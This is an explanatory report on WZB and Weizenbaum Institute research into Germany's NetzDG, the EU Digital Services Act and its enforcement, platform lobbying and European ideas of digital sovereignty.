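# WZB research on platform regulation, the Digital Services Act and digital sovereignty

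## What does the WZB study, and how does its research explain Germany's NetzDG?

The WZB Berlin Social Science Center is a publicly funded research institute. Its Politics of Digitalization group studies internet policy, including how states regulate online platforms. Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist and professor of internet politics at Freie Universität Berlin, has headed the group since 2013, according to her university profile, *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*. An undated profile from the research institute bidt, *Dr. Julia Pohle*, lists Pohle as the group's co-head.

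Much of the work also appears under the name of the Weizenbaum Institute, a federally funded consortium of the WZB, four Berlin universities, the University of Potsdam and a Fraunhofer institute. The institute's organisation chart lists Hofmann and the legal scholar Clara Iglesias Keller as heads of the WZB's research group there (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025). The political scientist Robert Gorwa joined the WZB as a postdoctoral researcher in autumn 2021, and his colleagues there included the political theorist Thorsten Thiel. These researchers often write with co-authors at other institutions, and their conclusions are their own rather than the WZB's.

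Two concepts recur in their work on platforms. Content moderation means the rules and procedures by which a platform removes, restricts, ranks or allows what its users post. Intermediary liability is the law on when a service is legally responsible for material its users upload. A state that objects to content on Facebook can change the liability rules or regulate the moderation itself. Germany chose to regulate moderation in 2017 with the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, the first law anywhere to prescribe directly how platforms moderate harmful content.

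### Demand and supply

In 2015 the German government asked Facebook for voluntary promises. Less than two years later it proposed the NetzDG, a law with heavy fines. In *The Politics of Platform Regulation*, Gorwa (2024) uses this change to explain why governments regulate platforms so differently. He began the NetzDG study at Oxford and at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, before he came to the WZB. He defended his Oxford dissertation in September 2021 and reworked it into a book at the WZB. For the book as a whole, he interviewed more than 75 people in government, industry and civil society, and obtained internal documents through freedom of information requests.

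Gorwa divides what a government can do into three strategies. It can contest a company's authority by writing binding rules and punishing breaches. It can collaborate, usually by negotiating a code of conduct that companies carry out voluntarily under the implicit threat of a law. Or it can try to convince a company, through private meetings, takedown requests or pressure on local staff, to act differently within its existing rules. Contesting takes the most money and political capital, but it could also bring the most change. Convincing is quick and takes little of either, but it works mainly when a minister wants a particular page or post removed.

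The choice among these depends on demand and supply. Demand is political will, or how badly the people in power want new rules. Shocks, elections and energetic politicians raise it, while companies, campaigners and foreign governments try to raise or lower it. Supply is the power to intervene. Gorwa divides this into regulatory capacity (staff, expertise, a market too big for companies to abandon, the votes to pass a bill), the institutions that can block a measure, and a country's norms about what a state may properly do to speech. Where demand is weak, he expects persuasion at most. Where demand is strong but the government's power to intervene is limited, collaboration becomes more likely. A government with both the will and the power can choose to contest.

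### The task force

In the summer of 2015 Germany agreed to take asylum claims from Syrians who had entered the EU through other countries. Reported offences against refugee housing rose from about twenty in 2012 to several hundred in 2015. The press began to ask why Facebook left racist comments online after users had flagged them. Heiko Maas, the Social Democratic justice minister, wrote to Richard Allan, Facebook's head of public policy for Europe, to complain. The two met on 14 September, and Maas announced a task force against illegal hate speech.

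The format was familiar in Germany, where governments had long handled media and internet questions through "regulated self-regulation", in which industry helps write the rules and applies them under state oversight. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter met with ministry officials, industry associations and four organisations that worked on child protection, racism and far-right extremism. After four meetings they produced a five-page paper, which was published on 15 December but which no company signed. In it, the companies promised to respect German law, remove reported illegal content within 24 hours and improve their reporting tools, all by mid-2016.

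To check whether the platforms were keeping their promises, two ministries commissioned a July 2016 audit from Jugendschutz.net, a state-backed body for online child protection. According to Maas's summary, Twitter deleted about 1% of the illegal content that users reported, YouTube 10% and Facebook 46%. Gorwa calls the research crude and unscientific because the auditors had a small sample and no proper access to platform data. These flaws made little difference politically. Maas wrote to Facebook again, though apparently not to Google or Twitter, whose results were far worse, and hinted at tougher rules at the European level.

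Demand was rising for other reasons too. A Hamburg court had rejected a complaint against Facebook because the company ran its European business from Ireland. Company representatives would not tell members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, how many German-speaking moderators the company employed. An adviser to one member told Gorwa that Facebook had in effect refused to accept the primacy of German criminal law, a grievance that is part of the wider politics of digital sovereignty. Then Donald Trump won the American presidency after a campaign full of talk about fake news. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was taking votes from both governing parties in state elections, and a federal election was due in autumn 2017.

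### Berlin and Brussels

Maas presented a bill in March 2017. He kept the task force's 24-hour rule and its proposed contact person for the authorities, and added two harsher provisions. Platforms would have to search for and delete copies of content they had found illegal, and archive deleted material for prosecutors. Digital rights groups and Reporters Without Borders warned of damage to free expression. The United Nations' special rapporteur on free expression pointed out that the bill rewarded takedowns and speed but had no real mechanism for auditing wrongful removals. Bitkom, a lobby group whose members included Facebook, Google and Twitter, predicted a "deletion orgy".

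This opposition achieved little in Berlin. The governing coalition of Christian and Social Democrats had a large majority, and its officials had spent nearly two years in the task force learning how the platforms worked. Maas could also present the bill as a defence of the *Rechtsstaat*, the constitutional principle that the law is supreme. Germany has regulated public expression more readily than the United States for about a century, and an employee of one large platform told Gorwa that the company had held back from campaigning partly because its own surveys showed broad public support for the bill. The US government, which might have threatened retaliation on the companies' behalf, did not intervene.

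The serious obstacle was EU law. Under the E-Commerce Directive, a member state may not restrict online services that come from another member state, and Facebook's came from Ireland. Germany also had to notify the European Commission of the draft and then wait three months for comments. It sent the notification on 27 March, so the waiting period ran to 28 June, two days before the Bundestag's last session ahead of the election.

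That left two days, so the Commission could have killed the bill simply by issuing a "detailed opinion", a formal objection that would have extended the wait by at least a month, past the final session. Officials there knew that the draft had legal problems. On 23 May the cabinets of the commissioners concerned met to discuss it. Andrus Ansip, responsible for the digital single market, wanted to send Berlin a political letter setting out the main concerns. President Jean-Claude Juncker, Frans Timmermans and Věra Jourová would not co-sign it. People present gave Gorwa several reasons. An objection might have looked like a public defeat for Maas in an election year, German officials pressed for hate speech to remain a domestic matter, and the Commission's only alternative was a voluntary code much like the one Berlin had just given up on.

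The two sides bargained in private. The amended bill of 27 June excluded messaging services and applied only to networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, which at first meant Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. It listed fewer offences and dropped the duty to search for copies. On 30 June the Bundestag debated the bill for 45 minutes and passed it, with the Left against and the Greens abstaining. Johannes Fechner, the Social Democrats' legal spokesman, said afterwards that his party would have liked more protection for users' freedom of expression, but that any new duty on companies would have meant notifying Brussels again and waiting another three months.

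Gorwa's conclusion that Germany could supply the rules "simply because it had the power to do so" comes close to restating the outcome. That power depended on three commissioners declining to sign a letter, which makes it hard to measure in advance, and Gorwa describes his terms as intentionally flexible. The narrower claim that concessions went to those who could block the law fits the history fairly well. The Commission held a veto and won substantial concessions, while opposition parties, companies and campaigners won almost none in Berlin, where the coalition had the votes. Public anger over hate speech therefore doesn't explain the form of the final text on its own.

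### What platforms had to do

The law took full effect on 1 January 2018. According to Rachel Griffin's *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* (2021), platforms had to give users an easy and permanent way to report content under some twenty provisions of the criminal code. They had to remove "manifestly illegal" content within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal content generally within a week, and tell both the poster and the complainant what they had decided and why. Any platform that received more than 100 such complaints a year had to publish a report on them every six months. Gorwa lists the archive for prosecutors among the provisions dropped in June 2017, but on Griffin's reading of the statute, platforms still had to keep removed content for ten weeks in case of an investigation.

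Gorwa puts the maximum fine at 50 million euros and Griffin at 5 million. The statute set the maximum at 5 million, and a general rule of German law on administrative offences raised it tenfold for companies.

The NetzDG did not change intermediary liability. Under the E-Commerce Directive, a host became liable for unlawful content only if it had notice of the content and failed to remove it expeditiously. The German law added penalties for running a bad complaints system. Platforms could be fined only for systematic failure, not for a single wrong decision or missed deadline.

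This detail matters for the main objection to the law, which is that platforms would remove too much. They risk a fine if they leave illegal posts up but only annoy a user if they take lawful ones down, so they delete when in doubt. Martin Eifert, a law professor who evaluated the NetzDG for the justice ministry, replied that this incentive is weak when no single post can trigger a penalty. Griffin adds that the law obliged platforms to check whether reported content was unlawful. A platform that deleted everything on request would arguably have broken it too. Griffin still thinks that liability for systematically removing too little could make platforms more likely to delete posts in doubtful cases, which seems right.

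The platforms' own reports do not show whether NetzDG led to excessive removal, because the removal rate cannot be interpreted without knowing how many complaints were justified. According to the reports, companies resolved most complaints within 24 hours and removed content in about a quarter of cases, a figure German scholars have cited both as proof of excessive removal and as proof against it. The reports are also incomplete, because most platforms checked posts against their own community standards first and applied German law only if a post complied with those standards. Facebook also steered users away from the NetzDG form. Its first report listed 886 complaints, compared with more than 200,000 each at Twitter and YouTube, and the Federal Office of Justice fined it. There are anecdotes of people using spurious complaints to get others blocked. Griffin guesses that over-removal may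 be rare overall but still fall heavily on certain communities.

### Did hate speech decline?

Gorwa's book examines how governments adopt such laws and deliberately leaves out their effects, so the evidence on those effects comes from outside the WZB. The most careful measurement is a natural experiment by two economists, Andres and Slivko (2021), one of them at the ZEW institute in Mannheim. *Combating Online Hate Speech* compares German Twitter users with Austrian ones, who also write in German and are subject to the same Twitter rules, but not to the German law. If the NetzDG had an effect, the language of German users should have changed after January 2018 relative to that of Austrians.

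Andres and Slivko randomly sampled Twitter followers of the AfD and its Austrian counterpart, the Freedom Party, and kept the 1,337 whose location they could establish. The comparison group consisted of the users in Austria and a few who lived in neither country. The researchers selected about 160,000 original tweets on migration and religion that these users posted between July 2016 and June 2019. Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, gave each tweet scores between 0 and 1. Andres and Slivko compared the change in scores among users in Germany with the change in the comparison group, accounting for each user's usual tone and for events such as elections and terrorist attacks.

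German scores fell by about 0.02 relative to the comparison group on toxicity and insults, and by 0.03 on attacks against someone's identity, where the average was 0.57. Scores for threats did not change measurably. The number of hateful tweets fell by roughly 10%, though with less statistical certainty. For identity attacks, this means about one fewer per user per month, from an average of nine. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the law, and when the economists tested a false start date one year earlier, they found no effect.

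So the law probably had a modest effect. Andres and Slivko regard their figures as a lower bound, since Austrians who read German tweets may have softened their tone as well. But the figures could also be too high, because much of the gap in the raw averages opened as Austrian tweets became worse. Their identity-attack score rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the German one fell from 0.60 to 0.57. The Freedom Party joined Austria's federal government in December 2017, weeks before the NetzDG took full effect, and controls for election days do not remove any effect this had on Austrian tweets.

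The experiment also cannot rule out excessive removal. The economists collected the tweets in May 2020, so their data exclude anything Twitter had already deleted. They found no effect on tweets about other subjects, which suggests that Twitter was not deleting at random. But migration and religion are the subjects on which one would expect an overcautious moderator to remove lawful posts. Most of the change came from tweets in the middle of the range, not from the most hateful ones, and Andres and Slivko infer that users were moderating their own language. That may be what lawmakers hoped for, but it could also mean that people were holding back harsh but legal opinions. The study cannot tell these apart because Perspective scores how hostile a tweet is, not whether it breaks the law.

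Griffin, then a doctoral candidate at Sciences Po, objects to the law's whole approach because a duty to delete begins only after content has been posted and reported. It does not address the platform's design, such as recommendations that lead people to hateful groups, ranking that favours posts that provoke a reaction, and buttons that let users spread a post without writing anything. She cites a leaked 2016 Facebook study which found that more than a third of large German political groups on the site promoted hate speech, and that Facebook's recommendations had prompted 64% of those joining. The NetzDG did not require Facebook to change this. One campaigner told her that the law merely encouraged platforms to hire lawyers and policy staff, while the engineers who could change the product kept working to increase revenue.

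Griffin interviewed seven people from German organisations that work against online hate. Six saw no reduction in the amount or visibility of hate speech, although two said that removals had become faster. Several complained about the reporting forms, which asked ordinary users to choose a paragraph of the criminal code. Griffin acknowledges that seven interviews with campaigners cannot measure how common hate speech is. The interviewees' impression does not contradict the Twitter results, because people scrolling through a feed would not notice a fall of two or three hundredths in an average score.

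Griffin's argument about design is the stronger part of the case and does not depend on the interviews. It also connects with Gorwa's history. In 2020, testers from the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy organisation, found that YouTube removed reported videos but left identical copies online. The March 2017 bill would have required platforms to search for such copies, but that clause was dropped in the bargaining with Brussels. Critics had reason to want it gone. A network of digital policy experts close to Maas's own party had called it a first step towards a censorship infrastructure. Griffin attributes the law's narrowness partly to the election timetable, which favoured small additions to systems the platforms already had.

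### Replacement

Parliament amended the NetzDG in 2021, giving posters and complainants a right to challenge a platform's decision, one of the protections the original law lacked. The EU was by then preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced the NetzDG and has applied to online platforms generally since 17 February 2024. In *Mixed feelings* (2024), HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, welcomed the change for countries that had no such law but expected setbacks for users in Germany. Bavaria's government, in *Kampf gegen Hass und Hetze* (2024), called the NetzDG effective and warned of gaps in the reporting of illegal content.

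The formal repeal followed on 14 May 2024, when the *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz* (2024), which adapts German law to the DSA, came into force and struck out the NetzDG's sections on complaints, deadlines and reporting. The Federal Office of Justice may still finish the fine proceedings it opened under the old rules. The NetzDG now mainly requires social networks based outside the EU to name someone in Germany who can receive legal documents, with a fine of up to 500,000 euros for those that do not.

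## How much public control does the Digital Services Act give over platforms?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps the E-Commerce Directive's liability rule, which protects a host until it knows about illegal material. It adds procedures that companies must follow when they moderate content. Public authorities can inspect these procedures and fine companies that neglect them. The Act does not specify which lawful posts a company must restrict, so public control depends on how far a regulator can overrule a company's judgement of what is harmful and what to do about it.

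### Duties by size

Every intermediary, even an internet access provider, must explain its moderation rules in its terms of service. Hosting services must also accept reports of illegal content and give reasons when they restrict a post. Online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must also run a complaints system, though small companies are exempt. The heaviest duties fall on "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights, pay for yearly audits, and give researchers access to data.

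The European Commission supervises the largest services and is the only body that enforces their extra duties. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise other services, normally in the country where a company has its EU base. Germany's coordinator is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator.

Secondary accounts disagree about when these duties began. Under Article 93, reprinted in Prighter's *Entry into force and application* (2025), the Act generally applies from 17 February 2024, but the Commission's supervisory powers date from 16 November 2022. Article 92, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, required the largest services to comply four months after the Commission notified them of their designation, if that was before the general date. The European Commission designated the first 19 services, listed in its *Digital Services Act* (2023), on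 25 April 2023, so their duties began that summer.

In the text published by the Council of the EU, the DSA requires a host to decide on a report in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but it sets no fixed deadlines like those in the NetzDG. If the report makes it obvious without detailed legal study that a post is illegal, the host counts as knowing about the post and can become liable for it. If a platform removes or demotes a user's post, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not leave the complaint to software alone. The user can then go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform, or to a court.

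Under Article 22, platforms must deal first with reports from "trusted flaggers", but they still decide whether to remove anything. A national coordinator can give this status to an organisation that has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. An organisation that sends many poor reports can lose the status.

### One risk, from assessment to fine

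Suppose networks of fake accounts promote one candidate on a video platform before an election. Under Article 34, the platform itself must look for such risks at least once a year, including risks from its recommendation system, and judge how likely and severe they are. Under Article 35, it then chooses countermeasures, which must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It might change what its software recommends or hire more moderators who speak the local language. The Commission can publish guidelines, as it did for elections in March 2024, but these are not binding.

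The platform then selects and pays a firm to audit it. Kausche and Weiss object in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* that auditors largely define their own criteria and may go easy on a client they hope to keep. The Act has some protections against this, including limits on how long a firm can audit the same company and what else it can sell to that company. After a critical audit, the platform must adopt the recommendations or explain why it has not.

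A public body has to form a view only at the enforcement stage. The European Commission can demand documents and explanations of algorithms, open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. The company can reply or offer commitments. If the Commission decides that the company broke the rules, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which the company can challenge in the EU's courts. As a last resort, the Commission can ask a national coordinator to seek a court order temporarily restricting access to the service.

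Enforcement can take a long time, as it has in the case of Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election amid allegations of Russian interference through TikTok. On 5 December 2024 the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data, and on 17 December it opened proceedings, according to its enforcement list. Romania held the new election in May 2025. By 6 November 2026 the Commission had issued several preliminary findings against TikTok on various matters but had not fined it. The prospect of a penalty may make a company more careful next time, but it can't protect an election already under way. Article 36 allows the Commission to demand quicker action in a crisis, but only over a serious threat to public security or public health.

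### Who shaped the text?

Platform companies had an interest in shaping these rules while they were still a draft. In *Platform lobbying*, Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) used the EU's lobbying register, press coverage, watchdog reports, and emails and minutes released under freedom of information rules to reconstruct how the companies lobbied between 2019 and 2022. Gorwa was then at the WZB, Lechowski at the Free University of Berlin and Schneiß at Kiel University.

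They distinguish five strategies. The first is access lobbying, which means meeting officials directly. Google disclosed 33 meetings with the Commission in 2020, seven of them with Commissioner Věra Jourová. Meta had the equivalent of 17 full-time lobbyists in 2022 and spent 8 million euros on EU lobbying. Smaller players had less access. When a holiday-rental association asked to see Commissioner Margrethe Vestager, her office offered a lower-ranking official.

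Companies also built coalitions. Allied for Startups, a group funded by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, argued that the rules would hurt small businesses. Companies used public relations too, and Facebook spent almost 7 million euros on related newspaper advertisements in Germany in nine months of 2021. They also funded research and events. A study funded by Google and published before the Commission had written a draft predicted a loss of about 85 billion euros in GDP.

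Recent theories of platform power emphasise the fifth strategy, mobilisation, in which a company with an app on millions of phones asks its users to complain to lawmakers. Gorwa and his colleagues found no sign that the large platforms did this over the DSA. They suggest that European users may not share the companies' views, or that commissioners are poor targets for such a campaign because they are not elected.

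The figures measure lobbying effort, and not all of it concerned the DSA. Kausche and Weiss, political scientists at LMU Munich, counted only meetings that clearly dealt with the Act and involved the staff of Vestager or Commissioner Thierry Breton. They found 13 for Google and 11 for Meta over the whole legislative process. Gorwa and colleagues decline to say how the lobbying affected the Act's text. They doubt that anyone could isolate the effect of one lobbyist's meeting, since the public consultation alone drew 2,863 responses and the final negotiations took place behind closed doors.

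Kausche and Weiss are less cautious, concluding from 214 documents that the DSA shows "weak regulatory capture", meaning the law leaves the public better off than before but mainly serves the companies it regulates. In their account, officials depended on the platforms' services and technical knowledge. Google and Meta used this dependence to shift the discussion from legal liability to "responsibility", and to argue that the law should not prescribe particular technologies. The Commission considered making a platform's protection from liability depend on its compliance with the new duties, then dropped the idea.

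The documents show that the companies wanted this outcome, but not that they caused it. Vestager had already said in October 2019 that the Act would keep limited liability, before the period Kausche and Weiss analyse, which starts in January 2020. Ten member states also wanted to keep the old principle. "Responsibility" is also not as weak as the argument implies, because the new duties are binding and breaches can lead to large fines.

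In *Favouring Platforms over Citizens*, Falkner (2026) compares the Act's final text with the alternatives proposed, leaving aside the question of cause. Falkner, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, collected 664 policy demands from 280 articles in two specialist news services and examined the four most disputed subjects. The EU adopted the weakest option discussed on liability, illegal content and harmful content. It adopted the second weakest on tracking and profiling, which was a ban on advertising to minors based on profiling.

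Falkner's comparison is useful because the Commission's first draft had already excluded many stronger ideas, and a study starting from that draft would miss them. But her scale treats more regulation as better protection for citizens. The far end of the scale is a duty to monitor everything users post, which would itself threaten privacy and free expression. She says that her labels carry no value judgement and that the interests of citizens and platforms sometimes overlap. The four subjects also leave out the audits and researchers' access to data, where the Act went well beyond the earlier law.

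### Opinion power

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Iglesias Keller, Ohme and colleagues responded that February in *Regulating Digital Platforms in Times of Democratic Crisis* (2025). All four authors were at the Weizenbaum Institute. Clara Iglesias Keller was also at the WZB, and Christoph Neuberger was also at Freie Universität Berlin.

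They are concerned with opinion power, the ability to influence public opinion by deciding what people see and whose speech spreads. Newspapers exercise it by choosing stories, and platforms by ranking and moderating content according to their own commercial interests. They concede that Meta was not abandoning a system that worked well, since fact-checking has limited effects and automated filters were often inaccurate. They object that one company could change the conditions of public debate by itself, and that Meta did so while promising to work with President Trump against foreign regulation. They also point to Elon Musk, who used his platform X to urge Germans to vote for the AfD.

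The DSA touches this power only indirectly. Article 34 names risks to elections and civic discourse, but the company decides in the first instance what counts as such a risk and what to do about it. It may use fact-checkers, notes written by users, or neither. Iglesias Keller and her colleagues therefore argue that the Act's value depends on enforcement. (They describe trusted flaggers as reporting illegal or harmful content, but Article 22 covers only illegal content.)

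They also want to extend Germany's rules on opinion power from broadcasting to platforms. Those rules presume that a broadcaster dominates opinion if its channels attract 30% of viewing over a year. The paper doesn't propose an equivalent measure for services that rank other people's posts, and it is hard to see what one would be. A limit on market share would not regulate how an owner may promote his own posts, which is the problem Musk poses. Their other proposal is for platforms that serve the common good, modelled on public broadcasting. It leaves open who would pay for these platforms and why users would move to them.

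An earlier article by Iglesias Keller and the political scientist Blayne Haggart, *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (2021), offers a way to judge such proposals, adapted from a test that political scientists devised for the EU. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say in the rules, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve the public. They found that proposals for governing platforms tended to focus on procedure and neglect the question of who makes the rules.

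By this test, the DSA does best on procedure. Users receive reasons and can appeal, and outsiders can read audits and risk reports. The Act also has input legitimacy that a company's own rules lack, because an elected parliament and national governments adopted it. But that legitimacy does not extend to a company's private decision about which threats to civic discourse deserve attention, since users have no vote on it. As for results, there is still little evidence on whether the Act has made elections safer or debate fairer.

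### Enforcement since 2025

When the February 2025 paper appeared, the Commission had not fined anyone under the Act. By 6 November 2026 it had issued three fines, totalling 870 million euros.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million |

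X was fined for deceptive "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The other two companies are online marketplaces. Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026) reports that AliExpress had failed to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Temu's case matters more for the argument about systemic risk, because the Commission's preliminary findings had rejected the company's own risk assessment as too general. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the plan that followed, under which Temu must analyse the risks of its own marketplace, reliably measure whether its countermeasures work, and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods.

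A company assesses its own systemic risks first, but its assessment is not necessarily final. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the year's cases as a test of companies' risk assessments, centred on children's safety and addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, dated 3 December 2026, likewise criticises Meta's assessment of the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, as well as its measures to reduce that risk.

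None of the three fines concerns elections or civic discourse, the subjects that worried Iglesias Keller and her colleagues most. It is easier to show that a toy is unsafe than that a recommendation system has distorted public debate. The Commission opened an investigation into X's recommendation systems in January 2026 but had not announced a decision by November. It also has few staff for this work. Kausche and Weiss cite a March 2024 press report that gave it about 123 full-time staff for the DSA, when Meta and TikTok each had more than 1,000 people working on compliance.

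This makes outside researchers important, since they can find evidence that neither the company nor the Commission has looked for. Under Article 40, they can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts, but for internal data they must apply to a national coordinator, which checks the project and sends the platform a formal request.

In early 2025 Iglesias Keller and colleagues complained of arbitrary refusals and poor data. Falkner cites a 2025 study of 27 requests across the EU that found useful data remained hard to obtain. The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. The Commission's decision against X shows that it will punish a platform for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It reached similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, but more than a year later had not fined either company.

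### The charge of censorship

In January 2025, Zuckerberg accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship", and the US government has since made the same charge. In December 2025, the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners, including the two directors of HateAid, from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress American views. In a July 2025 report, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued that platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so if they tighten those rules to satisfy the EU, Americans lose speech that their own constitution protects.

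The Digital Services Act does not define illegal speech, which remains a matter for national and other EU law, and it does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. According to Falkner's history, France and Germany wanted the Act to cover harmful but lawful content, but the Commission refused, partly to protect free expression. Falkner's complaint that the Act is too weak and the American complaint that it is a censorship law both concern this choice. On the duty to remove content, Falkner's description is more accurate.

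The enforcement record also gives little support to the charge. No platform was fined for leaving a lawful opinion online, and the two largest fines went to marketplaces with Chinese owners. The law professor Steve Peers (2026) notes that the list of very large services includes Chinese and European companies as well as American ones. Some enforcement also protects people who post. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026), Meta has four months to make it easier for users to challenge its moderation decisions as well as to report posts.

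Falkner adds that most people have little effective freedom of speech on social media anyway, because a few accounts with huge audiences drown them out and ranking systems favour provocation. That is a good argument for regulating ranking, but it doesn't address the fear that the state will put pressure on platforms, which is a different problem from being hard to hear.

The fear is most reasonable where Articles 34 and 35 are vague. Lawful posts can affect civic discourse, and a company facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover might demote them to be safe. According to the European Parliament's summary, companies must weigh their measures against restrictions on free expression, but they make that judgment themselves. Platforms must send their reasons for restricting posts to a public database, which shows how often they intervene and on what stated grounds. It does not show whether a post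 removed under a company's own rules was lawful, so it cannot be used to measure how much lawful speech platforms have restricted because of the Act.

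## What do European governments mean by digital sovereignty?

Digital sovereignty is the claimed capacity of states, companies or individuals to decide for themselves in digital matters. EU institutions use the term for platform regulation, such as the DSA, and for data protection, computing infrastructure and cybersecurity. When Germany took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in July 2020, it promised to make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv of European digital policy", but European governments had not agreed on a definition.

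*Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, December 2020) traces where the idea came from and sorts the claims people make in its name. Pohle was at the WZB and Thiel at the Weizenbaum Institute. The essay draws on policy texts and earlier research, so it describes how people use the term but does not measure what the resulting policies achieve.

### Why states seemed out of place online

For the sixteenth-century philosopher Jean Bodin, sovereignty was a ruler's authority to make final decisions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau transferred that authority to the people. Today the word means a state's independence from other states and its supreme power at home. In a democracy, it also includes the citizens' right to govern themselves. All these meanings assume a territory, so a network that carries data across borders looked like a threat to sovereignty.

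Cyber exceptionalism is one of two ideas that, according to Pohle and Thiel, made state sovereignty seem obsolete online. It holds that the digital world differs so much from everything before it that it needs its own rules. Its best-known text is John Perry Barlow's 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Libertarians who held this view argued that global networks fit into no single jurisdiction, that legislators are slower than programmers, and that people online are too hard to identify to hold liable. State sovereignty did not become obsolete, largely because the internet changed. Commercial services replaced much of the open network with closed spaces where a company can watch and steer users, and governments can put pressure on that company, as Germany did with Facebook.

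The other idea, multistakeholder governance, was less hostile to states. It gives the job of running the internet to everyone affected by it, including companies, engineers, campaigners and governments, who are supposed to decide by consensus. The main examples are ICANN, the American non-profit that regulates domain names, and the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN-mandated conference.

Hofmann (2016), in *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance*, calls the multi-stakeholder model a political fiction. She means that it helps people understand a disorderly world and sets goals they then struggle to meet, not that it is simply false. *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (2020), a later version of the argument, combines a literature review with her long experience of multi-stakeholder meetings. The promise is that the model will represent the whole world, make global rule-making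 democratic and produce better results.

Practice falls short on each of these points. The Forum sorts participants into groups such as government, business and civil society, which determine who gets seats on committees and panels. Engineers and campaigners complained that the original categories misrepresented them, and participants spend much of their effort holding the groups together. ICANN's most formal policy procedure has at least 15 steps, but its board makes the final decision on the advice of its staff. Members of the Forum do not agree on what would count as a result.

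Hofmann compares the model with its own promises, not with what governments would have done instead, so her findings don't support giving states control of the internet. Pohle and Thiel expect multistakeholder bodies to survive alongside states as a way of coordinating without binding decisions. This description fits the Forum better than ICANN, whose domain name policies are binding.

### Why sovereignty came back

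Pohle and Thiel give two main reasons for the return of sovereignty. A few companies had come to own infrastructure that markets and public debate depend on, and these companies were largely beyond ordinary political control. Then, in 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the scale of surveillance by American intelligence services and their allies. Pohle and Thiel find the response slightly paradoxical, because the revelations could have led to criticism of concentrated power as such, but governments instead asked for exclusive control over their own communications and data.

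*The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* (Pohle 2023) explains the change as a loss of faith in the "free and open Internet". European governments had long supported that ideal, although it also served American trade and foreign policy. Snowden showed them that they depended on infrastructure that others controlled. The growth of platforms made them aware of their dependence on foreign companies. The pandemic and the rivalry between the United States and China then showed that geopolitics also affected Europe's digital development.

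Pohle prefers this explanation to the common charge of protectionism, but both could be true. A minister may sincerely distrust American surveillance and also want business for a domestic supplier. Pohle's essay interprets a sequence of events and does not test which motive mattered more.

*Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025), the introduction to a journal issue by Pohle, Nanni and Santaniello, dates the term's breakthrough to 2016. That year, Donald Trump won the US presidency on a protectionist programme, the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds companies outside its territory, and China passed a cybersecurity law with rules on keeping data in the country. "Unthinking" means taking the concept apart and looking at it from other places. The issue includes work on India, South Africa, Uganda and Indigenous communities, some of whom claim sovereignty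 against a state. This broader coverage is a useful corrective to the 2020 essay, which is mainly about governments and Europe.

### States, companies and users

Pohle and Thiel sort claims to digital sovereignty by who is supposed to gain the power to decide. The most prominent claims would give that power to the state. China made such claims first and Russia followed, both treating open networks as a threat to their political systems. Western governments later made them because of security concerns. A typical measure is data localisation, a requirement to store or process data within a territory.

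Schengen Routing was a proposal of this type. Data sent from one European city to another may travel through an exchange point on another continent, where a foreign agency could intercept it. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest internet provider, proposed keeping such traffic inside Europe. The idea was publicly debated for a long time but never won enough political support. Critics feared that measures like this would break the internet into national segments. Pohle and Thiel add that localisation often has motives its supporters rarely state, such as easier access for domestic police and intelligence services and more revenue for local providers. Rerouting would also not have protected data that Europeans had already given to American companies.

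Economic claims about digital sovereignty concern dependence on foreign suppliers. France and Germany announced Gaia-X in 2019 to link small and medium-sized European cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet. A shared standard would let them offer an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A third group of claims, especially common in Germany, concerns individuals. Sovereignty here means people's ability to make conscious and independent choices about technology. Germany's research ministry set up a fund called "Human-Technology-Interaction for Digital Sovereignty", which defines digital literacy to include both skill with devices and critical thinking about the technology and what happens to users' data. The ministry calls this critical attitude *Datenbewusstsein*, or data awareness. Activists go further and recommend free software and encryption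 as protection against both companies and governments.

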